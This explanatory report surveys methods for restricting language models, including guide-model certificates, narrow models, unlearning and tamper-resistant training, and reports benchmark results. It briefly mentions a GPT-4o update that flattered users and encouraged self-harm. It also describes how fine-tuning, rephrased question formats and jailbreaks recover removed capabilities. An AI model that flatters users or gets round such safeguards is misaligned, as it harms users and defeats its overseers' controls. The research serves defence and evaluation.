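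| Upper bound for any prompt | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-14}$ |

The off-topic bound is $2^{20}\times 0.01^{10}$, or about one in 100 trillion. With the jailbreak, $L$ would give this exact answer about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), but the user of $M$ gets nothing. Making the answer more likely under $L$ only increases the ratio that makes $M$ reject it. To get $M$ to return the answer, an attacker would need a prompt that makes $L$ very unlikely to write it.

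### Test results

Emde and colleagues tried the method in three domains:

| Domain | General model | Guide | Off-topic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, the Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Other news, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Non-medical questions and answers |

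With $k$ set to reject 10% of genuine in-domain answers, at least 95% of the off-topic answers in each domain had a bound below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, the threshold that best separated medical from off-topic answers rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones.

Those answers came from existing datasets. In use, the general model writes the answers, and separating medical answers from off-topic ones seems to be much harder. When Llama wrote both kinds, Emde and colleagues' bounds imply that a threshold rejecting 1% of medical answers would let through more than half of the off-topic ones, while a threshold rejecting 20% would let through fewer than a tenth.

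A tighter certificate makes the system reject more legitimate answers. Limiting the probability of every off-topic answer in the medical test set to $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of the genuine medical answers. Without restrictions, Llama scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. When a question counted only if the system also accepted the correct written answer, the score fell to 66.7% at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $\epsilon=10^{-10}$, a loss of 9% and 35% of the correct answers, respectively. Letting $L$ try five times roughly halved the rejections of legitimate answers at most thresholds and made the bound only five times weaker.

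A guide can be much worse at the job than the model it restrains and still be useful for rejecting answers, so an operator has reason to use both. Emde and colleagues showed this on a toy task in which a model had to sort a list of numbers and produce a valid sequence. A small model with the guide's design, trained only on that task, succeeded 60% to 67% of the time, while the general model succeeded 91% to 93% of the time. The general model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't establish that narrow training caused the gap.

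### What the bound leaves out

The most serious gap is harm inside the domain. A tax assistant's guide is trained on text about income, deductions and offshore accounts, so it may rate advice on tax evasion as quite typical. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that VALID can probably stop a model from answering on other subjects but can't align its values. They treat the case of a supermarket's meal planner, which suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients, as a failure to stay in the domain. But a toxic recipe is still written like a recipe, so a guide trained on recipes might well accept it.

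The guide also evaluates each answer without the question. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer if the question is how often to file a tax return, but not if it is how often to shower. The medical tests mostly avoided this problem by focusing on answers of at least ten tokens and removing ambiguous ones.

Another limitation is that the bound applies to one exact wording at a time. In the example above, each off-topic wording has a probability of at most about $10^{-14}$. If each of the ten tokens had 25 acceptable choices, the same forbidden answer would have about $10^{14}$ wordings. Their bounds would add up to about 1, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The real total may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds over all of $\mathbb{F}$ is intractable, so they certify against the worst case in a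 finite sample.

This makes one of their examples too optimistic. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer a year from a forbidden list should aim for $\epsilon\approx10^{-9}$. Ten requests per second is about 315 million a year, so any particular forbidden answer would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a list of 1,000 forbidden answers, the same certificate allows up to 315 forbidden answers a year on average.

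VALID also needs the probability that $L$ gave to each token, which a firm renting a hosted model may not be able to obtain. If the user holds the weights of $L$, the method offers no protection, because the user can run $L$ without the guide.

### Supplying something narrower

A provider can avoid some of these problems by never letting the user talk to the general model, as Anthropic does with its code scanner. A government or company could go further by keeping a very capable model to itself and running simulated attacks for organizations that ask for them. The customer would learn where its defenses are weak without getting a tool it could use to attack others. But it could not ask follow-up questions or adapt the model to an unusual system, and it would have to trust the provider with its secrets.

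The other option is to train a narrow model from the start. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) argue for training models on a single domain, ideally with data from verified simulations. Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that analyzes how beams bend under load and is designed to be useless for everything else.

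Leitão Filho and colleagues report that all of the model's outputs were structurally valid and that its perplexity was 1.08, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 93% on average. These results are limited evidence of good engineering, because a well-formed and predictable answer can still contain a wrong number. Engineers can also solve beam equations with ordinary software, so it is unclear how much a language model adds.

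They conjecture that for a fixed computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by the breadth of its abilities can't exceed some limit, so narrowing a model would make it more reliable. They have no proof, and their argument depends on subjects being largely independent. That assumption looks wrong for tax advice. Someone asking about the tax on a divorce settlement needs a model that understands ordinary language, family law and arithmetic, and much of that understanding comes from text unrelated to tax.

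A narrow model, though, gives stronger assurance against off-topic misuse than a prompt or VALID can. Mini-Enedina can't explain how to write ransomware, even to a stranger who has its weights, because nothing in its training covered it. Someone could train it further, but would have little reason to start from a model built for beam calculations. Unlearning tries to provide similar assurance by removing knowledge from a model that already has it, while keeping the model's other abilities.

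How much ability is worth giving up depends mainly on what the model can do outside the domain. If a tax assistant runs on a model that anyone can use for free, an off-topic answer wastes a little computing time and perhaps embarrasses the firm. A well-tested prompt is probably enough, and a certificate isn't worth rejecting 15% of legitimate questions. The certificate is more attractive if the model has dangerous abilities that users can't get elsewhere and the permitted subject shares little vocabulary with the dangerous ones. A narrow model makes the most sense for a fixed technical task that needs little general knowledge.

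None of these measures helps much if the permitted domain is itself dual-use. The drug-discovery model that two researchers used to design poisons was already specialized, and designing toxic molecules was well within its domain.

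## Removing a capability from a trained model

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a separate filter or guide model that someone could leave out. If it succeeds, the model can't give the dangerous answer even to a user who gets past every filter, and every copy of the weights has the same protection.

### Two meanings of unlearning

Interest in unlearning began with privacy. Suppose a patient asks a company to delete her medical records after the company has trained a model on them. Deleting the files doesn't change the model, so the company also has to remove whatever the model learned from them.

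A strict definition of unlearning fits this case. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the part to forget (the forget set), and $\text{Train}(S)$ the model that results from training on data $S$. Unlearning is exact if

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D),F)\ \text{ has the same distribution as }\ \text{Train}(D\setminus F).$$

Under this definition, nobody could distinguish the unlearned model from one trained without $F$. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance and produces a slightly different model each time. Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for large models, so most researchers who use this definition accept a small distance between the two distributions.

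Papers on AI safety often use "unlearning" loosely, for any change that stops a model from showing some knowledge or behavior. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this in *Position*. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for its strict meaning and call the other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal, depending on what they do.

The difference matters most when the unwanted data also built a wanted skill. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical solutions copied without permission from a competitor's model, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. If the competitor demands that the company unlearn the solutions, the strict definition requires the model to lose the general improvement too, unless a model trained without the solutions would have had it anyway. Making the model refuse those problems isn't enough. The definition does allow the unlearned model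 to keep stating facts from $F$ that appear elsewhere in the training data, because a model trained without $F$ would still know them.

Neither result suits a provider that wants to restrict a model's purpose. The provider wants to remove one skill, such as making a virus more dangerous, and keep others, which is unlearning only in the loose sense. It doesn't care which documents taught the model the dangerous skill, and some of them probably also taught it things that vaccine researchers need. Yoon and colleagues accept that removing skills selectively is a useful goal, but it has no fixed standard of success. Without a retrained model for comparison, researchers can only check whether the edited model fails certain questions, and it may fail them while still having the knowledge.

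### Representation misdirection

The best-known questions for this purpose come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), whose published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To avoid giving attackers a manual, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge and left out anything they considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

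The same work introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method with which many later papers compare their own. It works on the activations that a model computes at each of its layers:

1. The researchers collect two sets of text. The forget set contains, for example, biology papers related to the dangerous questions. The retain set contains ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles.
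2. They make two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other.
3. When the trained copy reads text from the forget set, they push its activations at one layer toward a fixed random direction, which means nothing to the later layers.
4. When it reads text from the retain set, they push its activations toward those of the frozen copy.
5. They repeat this in small steps, changing only the weights at or just before that layer.

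Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the trained copy's activations on text $x$, $h_0(x)$ the frozen copy's, $u$ the random direction and $R$ the retain set. Training then minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2.$$

$c$ sets how far to push the activations, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to keeping everything else the same. The first version of the method, CUT, used a more meaningful direction. It compared the model's activations when a prompt described the model as a novice at a subject with its activations when a prompt described it as an expert.

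Li and colleagues reported these results for the first version, where guessing would score 25% on every test. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

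Both models' scores on the dangerous subjects fell most of the way to chance, while their average scores on general knowledge dropped only slightly. But Zephyr's scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU topics closest to the forget set, fell sharply, even though those questions are introductory.

Li and colleagues also thought that the knowledge was hard to recover. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations could barely predict the right answers, and an automated jailbreak that succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a later study in which fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Those examples can't have taught the model the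 missing facts, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

### Why removal spills over

A removal method can damage a model's knowledge of introductory virology and still leave the dangerous knowledge recoverable. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) trace both failures to the same cause. They examined the directions in which a model's activations vary most when it reads dangerous biology text. These directions represented broad ideas such as viruses and outbreaks, and even common words like "the". The knowledge specific to the dangerous text lay mainly in directions with less variation.

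In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions for the dangerous text also accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on related harmless text. Standard unlearning methods concentrated their changes in these 50 directions, and so did fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge back. Changing shared directions harms legitimate uses, and anyone who later trains the model on similar text will tend to repair them. The evidence for this explanation is partly correlational, but a method that Sondej and colleagues built to avoid the shared directions did much better.

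Measuring the spillover requires pairs of questions that share a subject but differ in purpose. WMDP has no such pairs because it tests dangerous knowledge and relies on separate tests, such as MMLU, for the wanted knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) provides 2,583 pairs covering 68 dual-use concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. Each pair has one harmful and one benign use of the same concept.

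Kale and Harris first fine-tuned models on both kinds of answer, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones. An AI judge scored how harmful the models' answers to harmful questions were and how helpful their answers to benign questions were. The difference between the two averages is the contextual separation:

$$\text{separation}=\text{helpfulness}-\text{harmfulness}.$$

A model that answers everything and a model that answers nothing both get a low score. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two models for comparison that never learned the harmful answers:

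| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on harmful and benign answers | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| The same, after gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The same, after RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and on refusals of harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

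Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, removed nearly all the harm but also most of the usefulness. RMU was the best of the four unlearning methods on this model, but it reached only half the separation of the model trained only on benign answers. That model is the reference under the strict definition of unlearning, at least for the fine-tuning stage, so RMU also fell far short of that definition.

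The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model might tell them apart partly by style. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, and they didn't tune each method's settings. The score gives equal weight to a point of harm and a point of help, which doesn't suit rare but catastrophic misuse.

Larger models may do better. In the Qwen family, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Part of that rise came from the larger model already being better at the task, but RMU's lead over the original model also grew, from 0.04 to 0.15.

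### The Reflection study

In November 2026 two researchers at the AI company Reflection published the most demanding test so far of whether unlearning can protect open-weight models. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, begin by stating what a successful removal would have to achieve. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. The edit has to satisfy two conditions:

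$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0)\leq\epsilon,\qquad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B),\ f\in\mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big)\leq\tau.$$

Under the first condition, the skills worth keeping may fall by at most a set amount, $\epsilon$. The second condition limits the unwanted skill after an attack. Each attack $a$ within a budget $B$ is applied to the edited weights, and the result is rounded to the precision at which people will run the model (the "cast"). The unwanted skill's score $M_f$ must then stay at or below the threshold $\tau$ for every attack and every question format $f$.

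The budget is necessary because no edit can prevent someone with enough computing power from training a new model from scratch. The maximum makes the second condition very strict, since a single successful attack or question format is enough to violate it. Tests therefore can't prove that a method succeeds, because there is always another attack to try.

Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and skills, mainly facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tested met all the requirements.

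**Question formats.** Two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B had learned to refuse certain geography questions, and they refused all 159 test questions when asked directly. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the two versions to judge each one with a yes or no. When the suggestions included the right answer, the two versions picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

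That is unsurprising for models trained to refuse, because refusal training doesn't try to remove the knowledge. But RMU had the same problem. Its deepest edits lowered accuracy on another set of geography facts to between 47% and 60% when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, but the model still identified every right answer when they used yes-or-no questions. All 24 RMU settings they tried on geography also damaged other abilities too much.

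An attacker would have gained little in the refusal test, however. Across all questions, including those for which no suggestion was right, the larger model scored 83.7%, while taking the small model's most frequent suggestion scored 85.2%. Recognizing the right answer helps only if the attacker can first get it onto a short list. Doing so is easy for a question like the capital of Canada, but it could be much harder for specialized knowledge that small models lack.

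When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the model's success rate on Perl problems declined slowly at first, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373. This was a single run, but it illustrates why stopping at a chosen level is difficult. In five later runs, they tried to stop once the model had lost enough Perl but before its pass rate in Bash, another programming language, had fallen by 10 percentage points. In three of those runs, Bash fell by that much before the model had lost enough Perl. The same thing happened in all five further runs in which they added Bash to the retained material.

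Editing one layer did much less damage to other abilities. All five single-layer runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage to Python, Bash and general text. But the target only required a 56% drop from the model's original Perl performance, so a model that started at 94% could still solve about 41% of the problems. After fine-tuning on just eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost, which would bring the model in this example back to about 68%. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so the edits must have left most of the skill intact.

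**Rounding.** Researchers usually edit a model at high numerical precision, but developers publish and run it at lower precision to save memory. Rounding can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In early Perl experiments with two other methods, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved low-precision copies than in the models during training. Rounding also undid most of the gentlest attempts at recovery, but it had almost no effect on stronger ones, so it doesn't work as a defense.

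Proud and Fram also tried four methods that first locate the parameters or features responsible for a piece of knowledge. None clearly beat untargeted editing. One lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it started to damage neighboring facts. Untargeted RMU could remove far more, but the researchers didn't check how much damage it did when it removed that much.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone isn't currently enough to make the safety case for an open-weight model. Their evidence supports this well for the methods and models they tested, but those models were small (67 million to 8 billion parameters). Perl also has a lot in common with Python and Bash, and dangerous biology may be easier or harder to separate from related subjects. An actual attack would involve many connected steps, and they suggest that disrupting the links between steps might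 be more selective than erasing individual facts, but they haven't tested this yet.

### More selective and more lasting methods

Several methods published in 2026 have better reported results but were not included in the Reflection study. Of these, RepSelect has the strongest evidence of lasting removal. It identifies the directions that dominate the model's response to the unwanted text and damps them before each change to the weights. Those directions are largely shared with harmless text, so damping them leaves changes that fall mostly on directions specific to the unwanted text.

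Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models, the largest with 15.7 billion parameters. The targets were dangerous biology, cyberattack knowledge, facts about real people, abusive answers about animals, and flattery. The researchers stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. An attacker then fine-tuned the model on related material, and the researchers recorded the attacker's best result. Even then, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original, and an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one who didn't.

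Ratios like these can exaggerate an improvement. If an older method's effect has shrunk to half a percentage point, an effect 40 times as large is only 20 points. The fixed limit on changes also favors a method designed to make few of them, though a provider that wants to keep its model useful would set a similar limit. I would most like to see RepSelect tested on Perl, because the study targeted knowledge and tendencies, and a skill that the model can use to do a job may be harder to isolate.

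*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also focuses on the less prominent directions in a model's activations. It tested only whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, and it warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

Das and Roy (2026) had more success than Proud and Fram in locating a capability before removing it. Their method, described in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, finds the parts of a model that most affect its dangerous answers, and then restricts the changes to directions that matter little for other tasks. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model kept only 87.4% at a similar WMDP score. The method also slowed recovery of the capability, but strong enough fine-tuning could still restore part of it.

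*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addresses the rounding problem. Many users compress models to 4 bits per weight, which is much coarser than the rounding in the Reflection study. The paper's method edits about 3% of the parameters and makes each change large enough to survive compression. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further, to 39.0%. The choice of parameters seems to have mattered, since editing a random set of the same size lowered the score only to 50.0% and reduced the MMLU score more.

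This removal was less selective than the MMLU results suggest. MMLU accuracy fell by only three points, from 60.3% to 57.3%, but accuracy on WMDP questions about knowledge the model was supposed to retain fell from 76.3% to 52.3%. Sadhu and colleagues define successful retention as a loss of no more than two points. The tests of dangerous knowledge were also all multiple-choice, so they did not measure how well the edited model could explain or plan something.

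A method can also be very selective without removing much. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) protects the directions that a model uses for benign questions and changes only the others. On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the share of harmful ConceptGuard questions that the model answered from 17.9% to 1.5%, and the model still answered every benign one. But the model's WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing. The method had almost no effect on a model that rarely refused beforehand.

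This also weakens the paper's evidence of lasting removal. The WMDP score didn't rise during 100 steps of fine-tuning, but the removal had lowered it by only about one point, so there was little to regain. On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, the same method lowered the cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a modest improvement over RMU for two older models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. Researchers can probably reduce the spillover considerably with the newer methods. There is much less evidence that these methods can keep a skilled attacker from restoring the removed capability, and most of it comes from RepSelect.

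### Unlearning in hosted models

Recovery by fine-tuning is a smaller problem for a provider that keeps the weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, which could restore a removed capability. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. But its method stores the removal as changes to the weights, which the provider can reapply with little compute after each customer's training. Reapplying them lowered the WMDP biology score even for models that had trained directly on the forget set.

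A company that hosts its model can also limit the harm from spillover. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Anthropic does something similar with Fable and Mythos, but uses classifiers instead of unlearning. Classifiers are easier to adjust when they block too much, but a jailbreak that gets past them reaches a fully capable model. Unlearning could protect against that, provided rephrasing the question doesn't bring the knowledge back.

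A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repeat the removal or keep the original for approved users. It needs protection that lasts once others have the weights. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by training models against simulated attacks, and others by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

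## Making safeguards hard to remove from open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and went back to an older version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in this way, because existing copies would still run even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put its downloads at more than three million a month.

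Users can delete any filters supplied with a model, so lasting protection has to be built into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove that too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Restricting who may download the weights helps only until someone leaks them. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but the weights leaked anyway.

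With enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer can at most hope to make this as expensive as training a similar model from scratch, because at that point the attacker has no use for the published weights. The practical limit may be lower. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that training from scratch involves large amounts of text irrelevant to the misuse, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes may need only the relevant part.

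### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than adapt it to a harmful task. They measured how much of a head start the published weights give the adversary. Let $\theta$ be those weights, $\theta_r$ a set of random weights, $D_n$ a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, and $M$ the performance that an adaptation method $f$ achieves. The head start is

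$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big).$$

An ordinary model has a large head start on almost any language task. An ideal self-destructing model keeps a large head start on everything except the harmful task, where its head start is zero or negative.

The method simulates the adversary during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, checks how well the copy has learned it, and changes the original weights so that the next copy learns it less well. It also trains the model on a desired task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to ruin the model completely.

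Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies in which they had replaced the pronouns with "they". The wanted task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. After fine-tuning on the blocked task, the model did about as well as one that started from random weights. An older method, which tried to remove the information without simulating an adversary, made no difference. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to hinder adversaries who used up to 1,000. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly after processing a small batch of examples.)

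The experiment showed that the idea could work on a small scale, with one harmful task that the developer had identified in advance and had data for. It didn't test whether people could still adapt the model to harmless tasks other than the one used in training, and being able to do so is a large part of why they download open weights.

### TAR's two loops

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the approach to a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts by applying an ordinary unlearning method, and then runs two nested loops to make the result harder to undo:

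1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge.
2. The outer loop tests the attacked copy on dangerous text and calculates a change to the weights that would make its predictions less informative.
3. It also calculates a change that would preserve the original model's performance on ordinary text.
4. It applies both changes to the original model, discards the attacked copy and starts again, for a total of 750 rounds.

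Let $a(\theta)$ be the weights after a simulated attack $a$, drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$. TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is small if the model still lacks the targeted knowledge after the attack, and the second is small if the model is still useful before the attack. The two $\lambda$s weight these terms. The retain term combines the usual prediction error on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the model's activations away from their earlier values, much as RMU does.

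The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in its 64 steps.

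They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions about dangerous subjects, where guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU questions about unrelated subjects:

| Subject | Original model | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Unrelated knowledge, original and with TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
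| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

On average, TAR did far better than RMU at keeping scores on dangerous knowledge low, but it lowered the model's score on unrelated knowledge by 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% of the time against the ordinary model.

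The averages also make the biology safeguard look stronger than it was. Most of the 26 attacks left accuracy near 25%, but six raised it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, almost the original score. A determined attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the relevant figure for such an attacker is 68% rather than the 35% average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some attacks unlike those used in its training, but they expected future work to fix this easily.

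### Independent tests

In their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the published version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". They also thanked several researchers from Princeton and Google for discussions. Those researchers had tested TAR themselves in the meantime.

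Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first repeated three of the original attacks on the biology safeguard five times each, changing only the random choices in the fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Some of the repeated runs failed, but the best run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, so an attacker could succeed just by trying again.

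Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on harmless biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. This restored most of the blocked knowledge, much as fine-tuning on unrelated examples had done with RMU. An earlier version of the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when asked the questions in its usual chat format. The newer version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful questions that the original Llama would have refused.

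The attacks in the original study were also less varied than their number suggested. In the preprint's biology test, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Peter Henderson, who worked on the new study, had helped invent self-destructing models, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to the idea.

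A second defense, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise, failed in similar ways. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for tamper-resistant unlearning.

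### TamperBench

Researchers who choose their own attacks can easily choose weak ones without meaning to. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had defenses. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one.

They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a test that considers whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, an attacker could appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them usefully. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under the most damaging attack settings.

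For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without a defense, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Larger models didn't seem more resistant. In a preliminary test, a harmful fine-tuning attack raised Llama-3's score to 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and to 0.83 with 8 billion.

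Defenses did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack in which only 2% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and adjusted the defenses to resist it. A defense called Booster then reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such a defense could help a company that doesn't want to remove a model's safeguards but fine-tunes it on carelessly collected data.

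TamperBench's main experiments test whether models refuse, so they provide little evidence about models that lack dangerous knowledge. They also mainly measure the worst result an attacker can achieve rather than how long it takes to achieve it.

### The tamper-resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the whole course of an attack. They define safety as the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. At step $t$ of an attack lasting $T$ steps, they multiply the two, and then find the area under the resulting curve:

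$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

This measure, the tamper-resistance integral, multiplies safety and capability at each moment, so a model has to be safe and capable at the same time to score well. The published scores are all below 1, so the area was evidently divided by $T$, which turns it into an average.

Suppose that researchers attack three models for 500 steps and test them every 100 steps:

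| Model | Safety at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | Capability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resists until step 400 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gives way quickly | 0.75, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Useless from the start | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 | 0.19 |

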